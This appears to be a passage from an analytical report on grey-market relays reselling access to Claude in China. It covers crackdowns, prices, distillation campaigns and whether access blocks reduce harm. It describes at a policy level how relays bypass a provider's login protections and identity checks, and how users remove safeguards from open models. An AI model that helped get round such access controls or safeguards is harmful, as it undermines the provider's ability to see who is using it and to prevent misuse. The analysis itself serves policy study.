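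Chinese authorities could act against relays on at least two legal grounds. According to Qian, most relays skip the registration that China requires of public AI services. The lawyer in China Newsweek also argued that bypassing a foreign provider's login protections could count as intruding into a computer system, or as supplying tools for intrusion. If police used the second ground, they would in effect be enforcing Anthropic's access controls. The police's reasons in the Shanghai case are known only from the operator's account.

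Suppliers became more cautious. One operator told the magazine that his supplier now required an internet content licence, which is available only to registered companies with capital of at least 1 million yuan. The operator was building a more expensive service with authorised models. Anthropic does not authorise sales in China, so a Chinese licence would not make a relay's access to Claude legitimate.

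The reseller trade survived the detentions. Team Cymru's count dates from after them, and in October *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to American models. The headline price was 10% of the official one, about the same as in May. If the crackdown had made access scarce, prices should have risen, unless sellers instead delivered less for the same money.

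### Do the blocks push people somewhere worse?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative moves use to places where nobody can monitor it. The paper is about models with published weights, though much of the evidence concerns other restrictions. In one survey, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. Qian applies a similar argument to Claude, writing that each new check has created a business that defeats it, and that the provider then sees the relay instead of the user.

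The provider still has some control over requests sent through relays. If a request really reaches Claude, Anthropic's content classifiers still examine it, but Anthropic can't tell who sent it or connect one person's requests across several accounts.

A block can be useful even if some users get around it. A bank in Shanghai would be reckless to build its customer service on an anonymous relay that might close tomorrow. A lab that collects Claude's answers through resellers may unknowingly train on another model's answers. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February got around the block, but the labs might have collected much more with ordinary access.

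Many users in China pay a tenth of what a customer in Paris pays, contrary to the usual argument that blocks make access more expensive. The block still makes their access less reliable and less private, and leaves them less sure which model they are using. The discount doesn't depend on the block, because cheap relays also accept customers in the United States.

A block can reduce the number of users without reducing harm. Suppose 1,000 people in a blocked country would use a model, and ten of them have harmful plans. If the block deters 80% of the harmless users and none of the ten, the number of users falls by 79%, to 208, but harmful use doesn't fall. The provider also finds the ten harder to identify. Distillation is different because a lab needs many answers, so a block that halves the volume helps somewhat.

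Some blocked users turn to Chinese open models instead. This can improve their privacy, because a company that runs DeepSeek on its own computers doesn't send its data to anyone else. But it also makes misuse harder to prevent, since users can remove the model's safeguards, and it gives Chinese developers more customers. Qian told WIRED in June that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones, and that developers noticed the difference in coding. As that gap narrows, fewer people have a reason to pay a reseller.

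Usage data can't yet resolve the argument. Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian implies that some of this was Chinese traffic passing through, but nobody has measured how much. Of 92 projects, 21 used resellers, so the practice was common among researchers whose papers reached two major conferences, but this count doesn't show what they would have done without resellers.

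A better test would follow the same developers through a change in enforcement, such as Anthropic's introduction of identity checks in April. If most of those who lost access stopped using foreign models or used them much less, the block reduced use. If they moved to relays within a week, the block mainly changed who could read their prompts. Providers could also investigate the risk of misuse with data they already have. Team Cymru has given them the addresses of the relays it found, so they could compare how often their content classifiers flag requests from those relays with how often they flag requests from ordinary accounts.
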